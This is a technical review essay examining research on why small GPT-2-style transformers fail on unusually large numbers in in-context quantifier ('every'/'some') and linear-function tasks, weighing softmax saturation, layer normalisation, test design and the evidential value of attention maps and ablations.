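For r = 1, the share is 0.95 at 3 and almost 1 at 70, so normalisation has nearly erased the difference between them. For r = 10, the shares are 0.29 and 0.99. If the logit is C times the product of two shares, ignoring position terms, the logit for 70 exceeds the logit for 3 by 0.05·C when r = 1 and by 0.70·C when r = 10. A gap of 6.4 guarantees a weight of 0.99 among seven tokens, which requires a C of about 125 when r = 1 and about 9 when r = 10. One token can therefore still take almost all the attention if the learned weights are large enough, but the gap levels off once the number is large.

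When the position vector is small, normalisation also makes 0.5, 3 and 70 nearly the same, while keeping them distinct from negative numbers. The averaging procedure needs this sign information, so a network that normalises first could average signs without a feedforward block to extract them.

The Toulouse papers describe their models as part of the family of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 normalises the vectors that enter each attention and feedforward block, and normalises once more after the last layer. The proofs in *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Naim, Bolte and Asher, instead assume that the model normalises after adding each block's output to its input. In that arrangement the first attention layer receives raw embeddings, so the product formula applies there. Later layers receive normalised vectors under either arrangement.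 The attention map for the opening example comes from the last layer, where the size of the 70 can't force saturation directly, so the learned weights must produce any gap.

Naim and colleagues found large differences in vector length among the word tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They take this as a sign that attention can concentrate on one large input in language as well as in numbers. But normalisation before attention largely evens out these differences in length.

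In the GPT-2 design, there is another way for a large last number to determine the answer. GPT-2 normalises only the copy of a vector that enters a block, and the residual connection carries the raw vector forward. Since each block receives a normalised vector, it can add only a limited amount. After the last layer the vector at the final position is

$$h=xW+p+U$$

where U is the sum of everything the blocks have added, including all the evidence from earlier tokens. U stays within a fixed limit however large x becomes. The final normalisation divides h by a spread that grows with x, so the share of U shrinks towards zero and the score approaches a constant that depends only on the sign of x.

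So unless this constant falls exactly on the dividing line, such a network gives the same answer for every list of a given length that ends in a large enough positive number. Some of those lists contain a counterexample and some don't, so the network must get some of them wrong. The argument holds for any non-negative attention weights that sum to 1, not only those produced by softmax. The result is derived for the limit as the last number grows, and how large that number must be before a real model gets close to the limit depends on the size of U. If the spread of U is 10 times that of W, U's share falls from 0.995 when the last number is 1 to 0.14 when it is 70. If the spread is 100 times that of W, U's share at 70 is still 0.82.

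### Boundary values

Naim, Bolte and Asher found a related limit in experiments with functions, where they extended the straight-line task to polynomials. They trained a separate 12-layer model for 500,000 steps on each degree from 1 to 6, drawing inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. For testing, they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients from wider and wider ranges, using 100 functions for each range.

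The models' predictions stayed between a fixed minimum and maximum, however large the correct value was. The group calls these limits *boundary values* and reports that they match the smallest and largest values in training. Naim and Asher report that predictions are close to optimal inside the limits, stay near the boundary value just beyond them, and vary randomly between the two limits further out.

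To find the cause, Naim, Bolte and Asher removed components and retrained the models. Removing layer normalisation eliminated the boundary values. The table gives the mean squared error for linear functions. It also gives the error from always predicting zero, which comes from Naim and Asher.

| Test coefficients between | With normalisation | Without normalisation | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
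| −1 and 1 | 0.000035 | 0.0000097 | 0.46 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.84 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 4.14 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.00 | 2.99 | 11.56 |
| −10 and 10 | 27.85 | 25.44 | 46.92 |

The errors fell in every row, including the first, where the researchers had expected normalisation to help. The researchers suggest that inputs between −1 and 1 are already well scaled. But in the widest range the error fell by only about 9 per cent, so the boundary values can't account for most of the error there.

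In their mathematical account, the output of an attention layer approaches a linear function of the last input x as x grows. Normalising this function divides one quantity that grows with x by another, so the result approaches a constant, which they identify with the boundary value. Without normalisation the output can grow, but its slope comes from the trained parameters and hardly depends on the examples in the prompt. One detail of the proof is wrong. For heads with negative a, the output approaches the smallest token, as the later version by Naim and Asher correctly states, rather than an average of the negative numbers.

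The later version also proves, more generally, that if a network computes its prediction by a continuous function of a normalised vector, all its predictions lie within some fixed range, whatever the earlier layers do. Such a network can't follow a non-constant polynomial over all real numbers, because the polynomial eventually leaves that range.

In the first version of their paper, Naim and Asher had earlier attributed boundary values to attention itself. They reported that the values persisted after they removed the feedforward blocks, layer normalisation and the residual connections. The 2025 version of the *SSA* paper also attributes them to attention. This conflicts with the workshop paper, in which the limits disappeared without normalisation. The theorem shows that a final normalisation is enough to produce a limit, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

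Raising the limit helped little. When Naim and Asher doubled the learned scale γ of the final normalisation in a trained model, the error for coefficients between −10 and 10 fell from 27.06 to 17.18, but the error in the training range rose from 0.000009 to 0.73. When they retrained a model with γ fixed at 2, the error in the training range was as low as before, but the error in the widest range rose to 38.68.

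A limit on the output doesn't by itself prevent correct verdicts on "every" and "some", because a verdict needs only a score on the correct side of the dividing line, not an especially large one. Verdicts can go wrong because the score approaches a constant as the last number grows, so the rest of the list has little effect on it. The workshop paper's claim that its limits apply to all tasks therefore carries over to "every" only in part. Its argument about a large last number rules out correct verdicts on some lists, but the bounded output only rules out fitting a straight line everywhere.

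### Failures without saturation

These results make it harder to treat softmax as the only explanation. Naim, Bolte and Asher treat it as a limitation alongside normalisation. Naim and Asher tested the role of softmax more directly in the later version of their paper. They found that attention became more concentrated as the test functions moved away from the training range. They then flattened the attention in trained models by dividing all logits by a temperature T.

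| T | Error, coefficients between −1 and 1 | Error, coefficients between −10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | 29.99 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 31.97 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 37.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 40.75 |

At the highest temperature attention is practically uniform, so saturation can't occur, yet the error is larger in both ranges. Changing the attention of an already trained model might itself cause errors, so the researchers also trained one with a flatter softmax from the start. It still failed outside the training range, as did models with other scoring functions. They also built a network that averages its encoded examples and has neither attention nor normalisation. Its error was 0.00007 in the training range and 41.92 in the widest range, so a network can fail in this way without a softmax.

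Accuracy can also drop when the inputs aren't large. A model trained on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1 became much less accurate on inputs between −1 and 0, which have the same magnitudes. The linear embedding doesn't seem to be responsible, because when small nonlinear networks replaced the linear maps at both ends of the model, the error in the widest range was 30.9 and the boundary values remained. Scale does contribute to the error. When Naim and Asher divided the labels in each prompt by their own typical size and scaled the prediction back afterwards, errors far outside the training range fell, but the error within it rose from 0.000009 to 0.10.

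All of this evidence comes from linear functions and other polynomials, where the correct output grows with the coefficients. A change that fails on those functions could still help with "every", which only requires the output to have the right sign. The group's own replacement for softmax did reduce errors on the "every" task.

One example in *SSA* does point to attention. The function is f(x) = x, and the first of five inputs is 100:

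| Input and correct value | 100 | −1.09 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −1.21 | −0.28 | 2.15 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

We learn little from the first prediction, because the model has no examples yet. The other four are for inputs of ordinary size, so a large vector at the final position can't explain their errors. The 100 and its label can affect them only through attention. The errors lie between 0.23 and 1.37, far below 100, as expected if normalisation limits what each token can contribute. But the example doesn't show whether the 100 received nearly all the attention weight or just enough to cause these errors.

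For "every", changing the large number's position in the list would help to separate the explanations. In a GPT-2-style model, a 70 in last place can determine the verdict through its own residual vector, without any saturation. If the 70 comes early and the list ends in an ordinary number, the 70 can affect the verdict only through attention.

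## What models trained on "every" and "some" get right and wrong

The Toulouse experiment on "every" and "some" exists in three versions. Naim, Bhar and colleagues first described it in August 2025, in *Improving in-context learning with a better scoring function*. *Scaled Signed Averaging* is a revision of that paper, and *SSA* is the final version, from July 2026. All three report the same main finding: models trained on ordinary numbers judge both claims correctly, even on lists much longer than those in training, but do much worse when the numbers are very large. The evidence for the two claims is a set of heatmaps and one printed example, with no error rates in the text. How much this evidence shows depends on what the test lists looked like and how well a simpler rule would have done on them.

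### Training and testing

Naim and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 18 layers. They report mainly on one with 12 layers, 8 heads and 22.5 million parameters, because larger models gave qualitatively similar results. Each training step used 64 new lists, so 500,000 steps used 32 million lists, or 1.28 billion numbers at 40 numbers per list.

The training objective for this task was *cross-entropy*, a penalty that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The penalty applies after every number, so the model has to learn the running verdicts as well as the final one. The main text of *SSA* gives training lengths of 11 to 40, while the appendix gives 1 to 40. The difference matters little because a list of 40 numbers also trains the model on its first ten. Some models trained on a *curriculum* of lengthening lists, which began at three numbers and grew by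 two every 2,000 steps. The lists reached 40 numbers after about 38,000 steps, less than a tenth of the way through training.

Large numbers were extremely rare in this data. Among 1.28 billion draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, only two or three should be above 6 or below -6. A 70 is therefore more than ten times as large as almost any number in the training data.

The researchers tested the models on lists of 10 to 200 numbers, with standard deviations from 1 to 30. The August 2025 version shows results only for standard deviations up to 10. For each combination of length and standard deviation, the researchers generated 100 samples of 64 batches each and computed the share of wrong answers. In the heatmaps, yellow marks a much higher error rate than purple.

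### Results for "every" and for "some"

At standard deviation 1, the softmax models predicted the correct truth values for both claims, including on lists much longer than 40 numbers. Accuracy fell sharply on deviant sequences, which have one or more numbers far outside the training range. In the final paper, Naim and colleagues write that the models then base their answers "almost exclusively on the largest element" ("solely" in both earlier versions). They report that one sufficiently large number consistently triggers this behaviour, but not how many lists they checked or how large the number had to be.

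The printed example supports this account for "every". The list 1, −2, 3, 70 contains a counterexample, and the model answers True. For "some" there is no printed example, only a heatmap in the appendix. The opening list couldn't serve as one, because 70 is itself a witness and True is the correct answer. An outlier can mislead a model that relies on it only if it has the right sign for the claim:

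| Claim | Outlier | Answer from the outlier alone | When this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number is positive | 70 | True | If another number is zero or negative |
| Every number is positive | −70 | False | Never |
| Some number is positive | 70 | True | Never |
| Some number is positive | −70 | False | If another number is positive |

A full test would fill in these four cases for outliers of several sizes and at several places in the list. None of the three versions tabulates the quantifier errors by the size, sign or position of a single outlier. The printed example covers one case, a positive outlier of 70 in last place. Since 70 is both the largest number and the last, the example fits a model that follows either the largest number or the last number when it is large.

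The group reports that replacing softmax also reduced errors on "some" claims, so the softmax model must have made errors on them. A model that always went by the highest signed value would make none, because that rule is correct for "some". The errors could come from large negative numbers, as the magnitude version of the shortcut predicts, but the text doesn't describe the lists on which they occurred.

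### Scaling a list and inserting an outlier

The heatmaps and the printed example test different things. Drawing numbers with a standard deviation of 30 is the same as drawing them with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplying each by 30. This changes no signs, so the correct answers for 1, −2, 3 are also correct for 30, −60, 90. A model that used only the signs would do equally well in every column of the heatmaps, and any extra errors at higher standard deviations must come from the size of the numbers.

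But a scaled list is rarely an ordinary list with one outlier. The table shows how many numbers in a list of 40 are above 6 or below −6, roughly the limits of the training data.

| Standard deviation | Share of numbers beyond 6 | Average count in a list of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 9.2 |
| 10 | 55% | 21.9 |
| 30 | 84% | 33.7 |

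Lists with one or two unfamiliar numbers are common only around a standard deviation of 3. At 30, most of the numbers are unfamiliar. The largest number also stands out much less than in the printed example, where 70 is more than 23 times as large as the next largest number. In a list of 40 numbers from a normal distribution, the largest magnitude is typically about a fifth larger than the second largest, whatever the standard deviation.

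Scaling up the numbers also makes them larger relative to the labels True and False, whose embeddings stay the same. In a first layer without normalisation, multiplying all numbers by 30 multiplies the logit between two numbers by 900, but the logit between a number and a label by only 30. A model that had learned to look up the previous verdict could therefore attend to the numbers instead. Normalisation before attention would limit this effect. With or without it, a high error rate at standard deviation 30 doesn't by itself show that the largest number determined the answer.

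Different rules would produce different error rates in the heatmaps. The next table compares rules on random lists of ten numbers with correct earlier labels. It adds two rules to those compared earlier. One copies the previous label, and the other uses the sign of the last number.

| Rule | Error on "every" | Error on "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer False | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Copy the previous label | 0.001 | 0.001 |
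| Sign of the last number | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Sign of the number with the largest magnitude | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Sign of the highest number | 0.998 | 0 |

These rates don't depend on the standard deviation. If the softmax model for "every" switched fully to the highest signed value at some point, its error rate on long lists would approach 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it switched to the largest magnitude. Published error rates could therefore show which reading of "largest" is correct, while the descriptions of the heatmaps cannot.

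Even exact error rates would not show whether the model follows the number with the largest magnitude or the last number, because both rules are wrong equally often. In a GPT-2-style network, a large last number can determine the score through its own vector, as derived in the previous section. At standard deviation 30, half of all last numbers have a magnitude above 20. The model could fail on many lists with such a last number because that is the number it is currently judging, without giving special weight to the largest one.

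### How far a constant answer goes

On long random lists, always answering False is nearly perfect for "every", and always answering True does equally well for "some".

The constant answer does worse if the score covers all running verdicts, because the early ones are harder to guess. Its average error over a list of n numbers is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}2^{-i}=\frac{1-2^{-n}}{n}$$

| List length | Error at the last number | Average error over all running verdicts |
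|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |
| 40 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| 200 | almost 0 | 0.5% |

The constant answer gets more accurate in both columns as lists get longer. About 97 per cent of its errors occur at the first five numbers. In the revised paper, Naim and colleagues say that a wrong prediction scores 1 and a correct one 0, but they don't say whether the prediction is only the last verdict or includes the earlier ones.

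The group could have avoided the problem by balancing the classes, for instance by making half of the lists entirely positive, but none of the versions mentions this. They describe only drawing numbers from a normal distribution, which very rarely produces lists that make "every" true. If 100 samples of 64 batches means 6,400 lists, a test at length 10 would include about six entirely positive lists. The heatmap for "every" goes up to 200 numbers and 30 standard deviations, but its cells from length 20 upwards would probably contain no entirely positive lists altogether.

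Success on long lists would then be weak evidence that the model has learned "every", because a rule that always answers False would also succeed. A harder test is whether the model can answer True for 100 positive numbers. Training would have given it almost no practice at this. Only about one in 32 million random lists would begin with 25 positive numbers, so the correct label after the twenty-fifth number would almost always be False. A model could learn from this that long lists are always False and still have a very low training error.

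Position encoding also makes the result on long lists harder to interpret. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in its input. A list of 40 numbers with 39 labels has 79 tokens, while a list of 200 has 399. If the Toulouse models kept this feature, training never adjusted the vectors for the last 320 positions. A model with a correct procedure might handle them, but so might a model that had learned to always answer False.

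The models' errors are more informative than their correct answers. A model that always answered False to "every" claims would be right on nearly every list, whether the standard deviation was 1 or 30. The softmax model for "every" makes many more errors at 30 than at 1, and on random lists of 20 or more numbers, almost all of these must be cases where it answers True despite a counterexample. The size of the numbers therefore changes its answers, whatever it does on ordinary lists. By the same reasoning, the "some" model's errors on long random lists are cases where it answers False despite a witness.

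Balancing the test lists would show whether the model can recognise a long list without counterexamples. At each length, half the lists could be entirely positive and the other half could contain one negative number, so a model that always answers False would be wrong half the time. If the group did balance its lists without mentioning it, the success at length 200 is much stronger evidence than it appears.

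### The label before the last number

The earlier verdicts in the prompt also make the task easier. If they are correct, the running-state procedure needs only the last label and the last number.

The last number in a random list seldom affects the label. After nine numbers, the label for "every" is still True in only one list in 512. In a list of 40, the model needs to check the sign of the current number at only two positions on average, including the first, which has no earlier label. At the other 38 it can copy the previous label. Training still provides about 64 million positions where the sign matters, so the model has plenty of opportunity to learn the complete rule for short lists. But even a model that only copied labels and guessed at the first number would average 2.5 per cent error over 40 running verdicts, the same as one that always answered False.

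The labels in the printed example are correct, and the training formula in *SSA* also places the true value after each number. *SSA* states that test prompts contain the correct earlier values for the straight-line task, but doesn't state this for the quantifier tests. With correct labels, a long list is in principle no harder than a short one, but a model that had to continue from its own answers would carry its mistakes forward.

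Naim and colleagues argue that their tasks require the model to look at many tokens in the context and that softmax prevents this on deviant sequences. That is true of a list without labels, but in the printed example the model needed only the False just before the 70. The pattern around that label was familiar, since 7 out of 8 random lists have the label False after three numbers. The failure at 70 therefore shows that one unusually large number can override a label already in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model has difficulty combining evidence from a long list.

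The two explanations call for different tests. Removing the earlier labels would force the model to find the counterexample itself. Keeping the labels and replacing only the last number with increasingly large ones would show at what size the model stops following the last label. The rest of the list could stay the same each time, which would keep the correct answer and the position of the outlier fixed.

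### One outlier in the straight-line task

The group ran a test with a single outlier on its other task, continuing a straight line f(x) = ax + b from example points. Models had already failed on this task outside the training range. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 models on it and distinguished two meanings of "learning a function". In the weaker sense, which the later papers adopt, low error on familiar data is enough. In the stronger sense, the model has to work out a and b from the points in the prompt, which ordinary regression can do exactly from two points if there is no noise.

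Their models learned linear functions only in the weaker sense. Even many small models had errors near zero when a, b and the inputs were all drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. When the researchers widened the distribution of a and b, the errors grew quickly. The table gives the mean squared error of the 12-layer model and the error from always predicting zero.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 12-layer model | Always predicting 0 |
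|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.31 |

Larger models did better but still had large errors. At a standard deviation of 10, the error was 153.2 for a model with one layer and one head, and 64.6 for an 18-layer model with 8 heads. The wider lines are not inherently hard to continue, since averaging the values of the three nearest example points gave an error of 4.01 in the same comparison, although it is unclear from the caption which distribution of inputs this method used.

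The later papers add the outlier test. The first input comes from a distribution with a larger standard deviation, while all other inputs and the coefficients keep a standard deviation of 1. Naim and colleagues report these errors for the 12-layer softmax model:

| Standard deviation of the first input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000064 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.21 |
| 70 | 1.87 |
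| 100 | 2.20 |

The last figure is about as high as the 2024 paper's error of 2.19 for always predicting zero under ordinary conditions. On this measure, one outlier at the start of the prompt can make the model no better than one that ignores the prompt. Widening the coefficients to a standard deviation of 10 raised the error to only about 37 per cent of the error from always predicting zero.

An outlier should make this task easier for a method that finds the line, because all the points lie exactly on it, and a point at x = 100 and any second point determine the slope very precisely. The increase in error means that the model is not using the outlier this way. It also shows that the model has trouble with a large number even when it is useful evidence, unlike the 70 in the opening "every" example, which was irrelevant.

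This test puts the outlier first, and its score leaves out the first two predictions, so it covers only predictions for inputs of ordinary size. As in the example f(x) = x with a first input of 100, the first point can affect those predictions only through attention. The test is therefore direct evidence that an early outlier can disrupt later predictions. The printed "every" example cannot provide this evidence because its outlier comes last. In the 2024 study, one head in the last layer of an attention-only model largely ignored the first point after the sixth prediction, but that was on familiar data and may not hold when the first point is very large.

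The table gives the spread of the first input, not its value. At a standard deviation of 100, about half of the first inputs have a magnitude below 67, and nearly 5 per cent are below 6. The averages therefore mix large outliers with ordinary numbers and can't show the size at which the errors begin. They also combine early and late predictions, which could hide much larger errors near the beginning. In the printed prompt that starts with 100, the first few predictions are poor, but Naim and colleagues say in the revised paper that the model eventually begins to recover.

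The published figures also vary between tables. For coefficients with a standard deviation of 10, the revised paper gives an error of 45.35 for its 12-layer, 8-head softmax model in one table and 73.5 for a model of the same description in another, without explaining the difference. Separate training runs might account for it, but the group reports no spread across runs for either the straight-line or the quantifier models. A single error rate for one trained model is therefore limited evidence. Variation of that size is still far too small to explain the jump from 0.000064 to 2.20.

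The result doesn't transfer directly to "every" and "some". In the straight-line task, a large input usually comes with a large value. If a = 2 and b = 0, the point at 100 has the value 200, so the prompt contains two unusual tokens. In the quantifier task, the label is always True or False, however large the input is. The measures also differ. Squared error counts every deviation from the correct value, but a True or False answer is wrong only if the score crosses the dividing line. An early outlier might therefore move the score for "every" considerably without changing the answer.

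The corresponding quantifier test could use the prompt (70, True, −2, False, 3). If the model answered True, the early 70 would have overridden both the counterexample and the correct last label. If it answered False, the original error might depend on the large number coming last.

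## What attention maps, ablations and probes show about the shortcut

Several mechanisms could produce the wrong answer at 70, so Naim and colleagues examined the attention weights for the opening example, trained models without some of the usual components, and tested whether the model can identify the sign of a single large number. They conclude that the failure originates in attention and that softmax is a primary cause. Attention seems to concentrate when a large number comes last, but it is unclear whether the number's size or its position causes this, and whether the concentration causes the wrong answer.

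### The published attention map

An *attention map* displays attention weights as colours. The one in *SSA* runs from dark blue for weights near 0 to yellow for weights near 1. It covers the seven tokens of the opening example and shows the weights for the last position, where the model has to give the verdict. Naim and colleagues report that the 70 receives nearly all the weight. They take this as direct confirmation of their saturation argument and conclude that the model answers True "based solely on the large value".

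The final paper doesn't name the layer or head that the attention map comes from. In an earlier version, Naim and colleagues wrote that they had examined the last layer. The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each, so the last position alone has 96 sets of attention weights. The map shows one of these sets, or perhaps an average over several heads.

An attention map is better evidence of which numbers a head uses in the first layer than in later ones. In the first layer, the vector for 70 contains only the number and possibly its position, so a head that attends only to that vector gets no information about the −2. By the twelfth and last layer, earlier layers may have copied the −2 or the last False into the vector at the final position, so a head that gives all its weight to that position could still be using the rest of the list.

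Other research suggests that networks do work this way. *All for One* (Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models do mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from other tokens. Naim and colleagues cite it in *SSA* as an example of models relying too much on the final token, but the finding also means that a model can rely heavily on the final token and still use the whole prompt.

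A map from the last layer can't confirm that long embeddings force saturation either, because only the first layer can receive the embeddings directly. The earlier version also claims that softmax pushes the scores of negative values towards zero, but this is true of negative logits, and a negative number can have a high logit, as −2 did in the head with a = −0.5.

### The largest number is also the last one

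The 70 is both the largest number in the prompt, by value and by magnitude, and the last token, from which the head computes its query. A head that attends to the largest number would produce the published map, but so would a head in which every token attends to itself.

A simple control would be an attention map for the same prompt with 0.5 in place of 70. If the model correctly answered False there and the head still gave nearly all its weight to the last token, that concentration would be normal for this head and couldn't explain the error at 70. Neither *SSA* nor the earlier version prints a map for an ordinary list. Heads in working language models often concentrate on one token too. In their review of earlier work, Naim and colleagues mention that many heads in early layers attend almost exclusively to the first token.

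Size and position may also act together. In the earlier head with a = 0.01, the 70 has a logit of 49 when it comes last. If the 70 came earlier and the list ended in 3, the logit for the 70 would be 2.1.

Measurements on another task provide better evidence that attention concentrates. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied a model of the same size that continues straight lines. They kept the example points within the training range of −1 to 1 and drew only the last input from wider and wider ranges. For each head in the first layer, they measured the gap between the two highest logits and the *effective context size*:

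$$\mathrm{ECS}=\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j^2}$$

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j at the last position. The effective context size is n when n tokens share the weight equally, so it is 1 when one token has all the weight. The gap grew as the last input moved out of the training range. The effective context size fell to about 1.8 when the last input came from the range −9 to 9.

In a single head, a size of 1.8 would mean the top token has between 67 and 75 per cent of the weight. The reported value is an average over heads, so some heads may have been fully saturated while others still used several tokens. Either way, the last position drew on only a small part of the prompt.

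This experiment has the same confound as the attention map, because the unusual number was again the last one. The effective context size also doesn't show which token gets the weight. Under the product formula, a large last number widens all the gaps between logits, whichever token has the highest logit. The results therefore support saturation, but they don't show that attention goes to the largest element.

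### Models without attention or feedforward blocks

An *ablation* removes a component from a network to find out what depends on it. Naim and colleagues trained some models with only attention and others with only feedforward blocks. They report that the attention-only models did about as well as full models and failed in the same way on deviant sequences, while the feedforward-only models didn't learn in context at all. They argue from this that attention is necessary and sufficient for their tasks. Since the failure also occurs without feedforward blocks, they attribute it to attention, and they call the scoring function the "prime suspect".

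The published figures for this comparison come from the straight-line task, with ordinary inputs and wider ranges of coefficients. In the earlier version, Naim and colleagues give these mean squared errors:

| Standard deviation of a and b | Full model, 12 layers, 8 heads | Attention-only, 12 layers, 8 heads | Attention-only, 2 layers, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 3.47 |
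| 5 | 2.9 | 3.92 | 7.88 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 79.13 | 95.03 |

In the 12-layer model, leaving out the feedforward blocks raised the error by about a third at a standard deviation of 5 and by 8 per cent at 10, so the blocks are not the main source of these errors. The group reports the same finding for "every" and "some" but gives no figures.

The last column qualifies the claim that attention is sufficient. Even on familiar data, the two-layer model had an error of 1.17, compared with about 2 for always predicting zero. But the number of layers isn't the only factor. In the polynomial experiments, Naim and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models with 8 heads, and the models' errors rounded to 0.00 within the training range for degrees 1 to 3. With coefficients between −10 and 10, the errors were between 39 and 46.

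The feedforward-only models were bound to fail on straight lines. A feedforward block processes each position separately, so at the last position the model has the last input but none of the points that determine the line. Any network that can't move information between tokens would fail for the same reason. The result shows that the task needs a way to move that information, but not whether softmax is a good one.

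On "every", a model without attention could even appear to succeed. Suppose that it knows only the current number and its position in the list. At the first position it can always be right. At the second it can answer True for a positive number, which is wrong in a quarter of all lists. From the third position on it can always answer False, which is wrong with probability 1/2ⁱ at position i. The expected number of errors in a list of n numbers is then

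$$\frac14+\sum_{i=3}^{n}2^{-i}=\frac12-2^{-n}$$

For 40 numbers, that is an average error of 1.25 per cent over all running verdicts, half the error rate of always answering False. A feedforward-only model with information about position could reach this rate without using any earlier number or label. If Naim and colleagues found that such models also failed on the quantifier task, they must have used a stricter measure than average error on random lists, or the models must have failed to learn an easy solution.

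The attention-only result shows that the failure doesn't need feedforward blocks, but attention may not be the cause. An attention-only model still has an embedding and an output layer, and it normally also has residual connections and layer normalisation. A large last number can determine the answer through those components, as the earlier analysis of GPT-2 showed. Researchers would have to change them too to rule them out, and *SSA* reports no such ablation for "every" or "some".

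Even if the failure originates in attention, softmax is only one step of attention, and a very large number also affects the logits and the value vectors. Naim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the polynomial paper, where they write that the attention-only ablation does not establish whether concentration is involved when performance degrades, so they also measured the effective context size.

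### The sign of a single number

The model might also fail on 70 because it can't process such a large number at all. To check this, Naim and colleagues gave the 12-layer softmax model one number per prompt and asked for its sign. They drew 64 numbers at each standard deviation from 1 to 29, and the model classified all of them correctly.

That makes 1,856 correct answers in a row. At a standard deviation of 29, about half of the numbers have a magnitude above 20, so the test covers many values far outside the training range, but on average about four of the 1,856 numbers would be above 70 or below −70. With no errors in the 64 trials at each standard deviation, the 95 per cent upper limit for the true error rate at any one of them is about 4.6 per cent.

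In the main text, Naim and colleagues describe this as a test of individual numbers "in deviant sequences", but each prompt contained only one number. Such a prompt is the first step of the ordinary task, since "every number so far is positive" and "some number so far is positive" are both true of a single number exactly when it is positive. The model was trained on this step in each of its 32 million training lists, though almost always with small numbers.

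With only one token, softmax always gives that token a weight of 1, so every attention head in every layer is saturated from the start. The test therefore shows that the rest of the network can detect the sign of a large number when no other token receives attention. This fits the saturation account of the opening example, in which the model processes the 70 as if it were alone. It fits equally well with the possibility that a large last number determines the answer through its own vector, because the large number is always last in these prompts.

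The single-number test is less informative about the −2 in the opening example. But in a decoder, the 70 can't change anything at the positions before it, so the vectors for −2 and the False that follows it are the same whether the list ends in 70 or 0.5. If the model can use those vectors to answer correctly when the list ends in 0.5, the necessary information is still there when it ends in 70. Naim and colleagues are therefore right that the model had the information it needed, although this follows from the decoder's design rather than the single-number test. The failure must arise in how the last position gathers or uses that information.

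The design allows a large number early in a list to affect every later vector. If the list begins with 70, the network might already represent a later −2 wrongly at its own position. A prompt with only one number can't test for this.

A *probe* could help locate the error. This is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. For the opening example, the probe would predict from the vector at the last position whether the list contains a counterexample. Researchers could train it on ordinary lists and then apply it after each of the 12 layers to lists that end in a large number. If it worked up to the eleventh layer and failed only after the twelfth, the error would come from the last layer. If it failed after every layer, information about the counterexample would probably never have reached the last position in a usable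 form. The probe might also fail because the vectors were unfamiliar, so researchers would need to train it on some lists with large numbers before a failure was informative.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, mainly on text classification. They could often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. If many sets of weights lead to the same answer, the particular weights in a map are poor evidence of why the model gave it.

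Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding other attention weights for individual examples doesn't produce a working alternative model. Two of the stricter checks they proposed would be easy to apply to the quantifier models. One is to compare the attention weights of models trained from different random starts, to see how much they vary by chance. The other is to fix the attention weights at equal values and train the rest of the network. If that model judged "every" equally well, the task wouldn't require learned attention weights. The published map comes from a single example, and the group reports neither check for it.

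*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024), by two of the *SSA* researchers, defends attention weights as explanations, provided they are *faithful*. A feature of the computation faithfully explains an output if the feature is present and the output would have been different without it. *SSA*'s proposed explanation is that the head gave almost all its weight to the 70. The attention map shows that it did. To show that the output depended on this weight, someone would have to change it and find that the model then answers False.

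Naim and Asher also examine how often different attention weights give the same output. For a given list, a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. When a prompt has more than d + 1 tokens, where d is the length of each value vector, many combinations of weights must give the same sum. The Toulouse models divide vectors of 256 entries among 8 heads, so d is 32 and the limit is 33 tokens. Lists of 18 or more numbers, with their labels, exceed that limit.

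The same problem can arise in the first layer even with the opening example, which has only seven tokens. Without normalisation or position information, every number's value vector is a multiple of one vector, so the head outputs that vector times a weighted average of the numbers. A head that attends only to the 3 then has the same output as one that gives 6.9 per cent of its weight to the 70 and the rest to the −2. Anyone comparing only their attention maps would think the heads were doing different things.

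This objection is weak when nearly all the weight is on the 70. Because 70 is the highest number, moving weight to any other token lowers the average, so no other weights produce an output of 70. In this simplified layer, saturation on the highest number is one of the few attention patterns that can be inferred from the output.

To deal with the ambiguous cases, Naim and Asher propose *efficient attention*, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They report experiments on four datasets in which replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the predictions. They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which matters because negative shares are hard to interpret. The proof fails, as the numbers of the opening example show. In the simplified layer, without the labels, the method amounts to fitting a straight line to the weights:

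| Number | Attention weight | Efficient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.006 |
| −2 | almost 0 | −0.037 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 0.034 |
| 70 | almost 1 | 0.997 |

The efficient weights sum to 1 and give the same output, but one of them is negative. The difference doesn't matter for this map, because the 70 still has a weight of almost 1.

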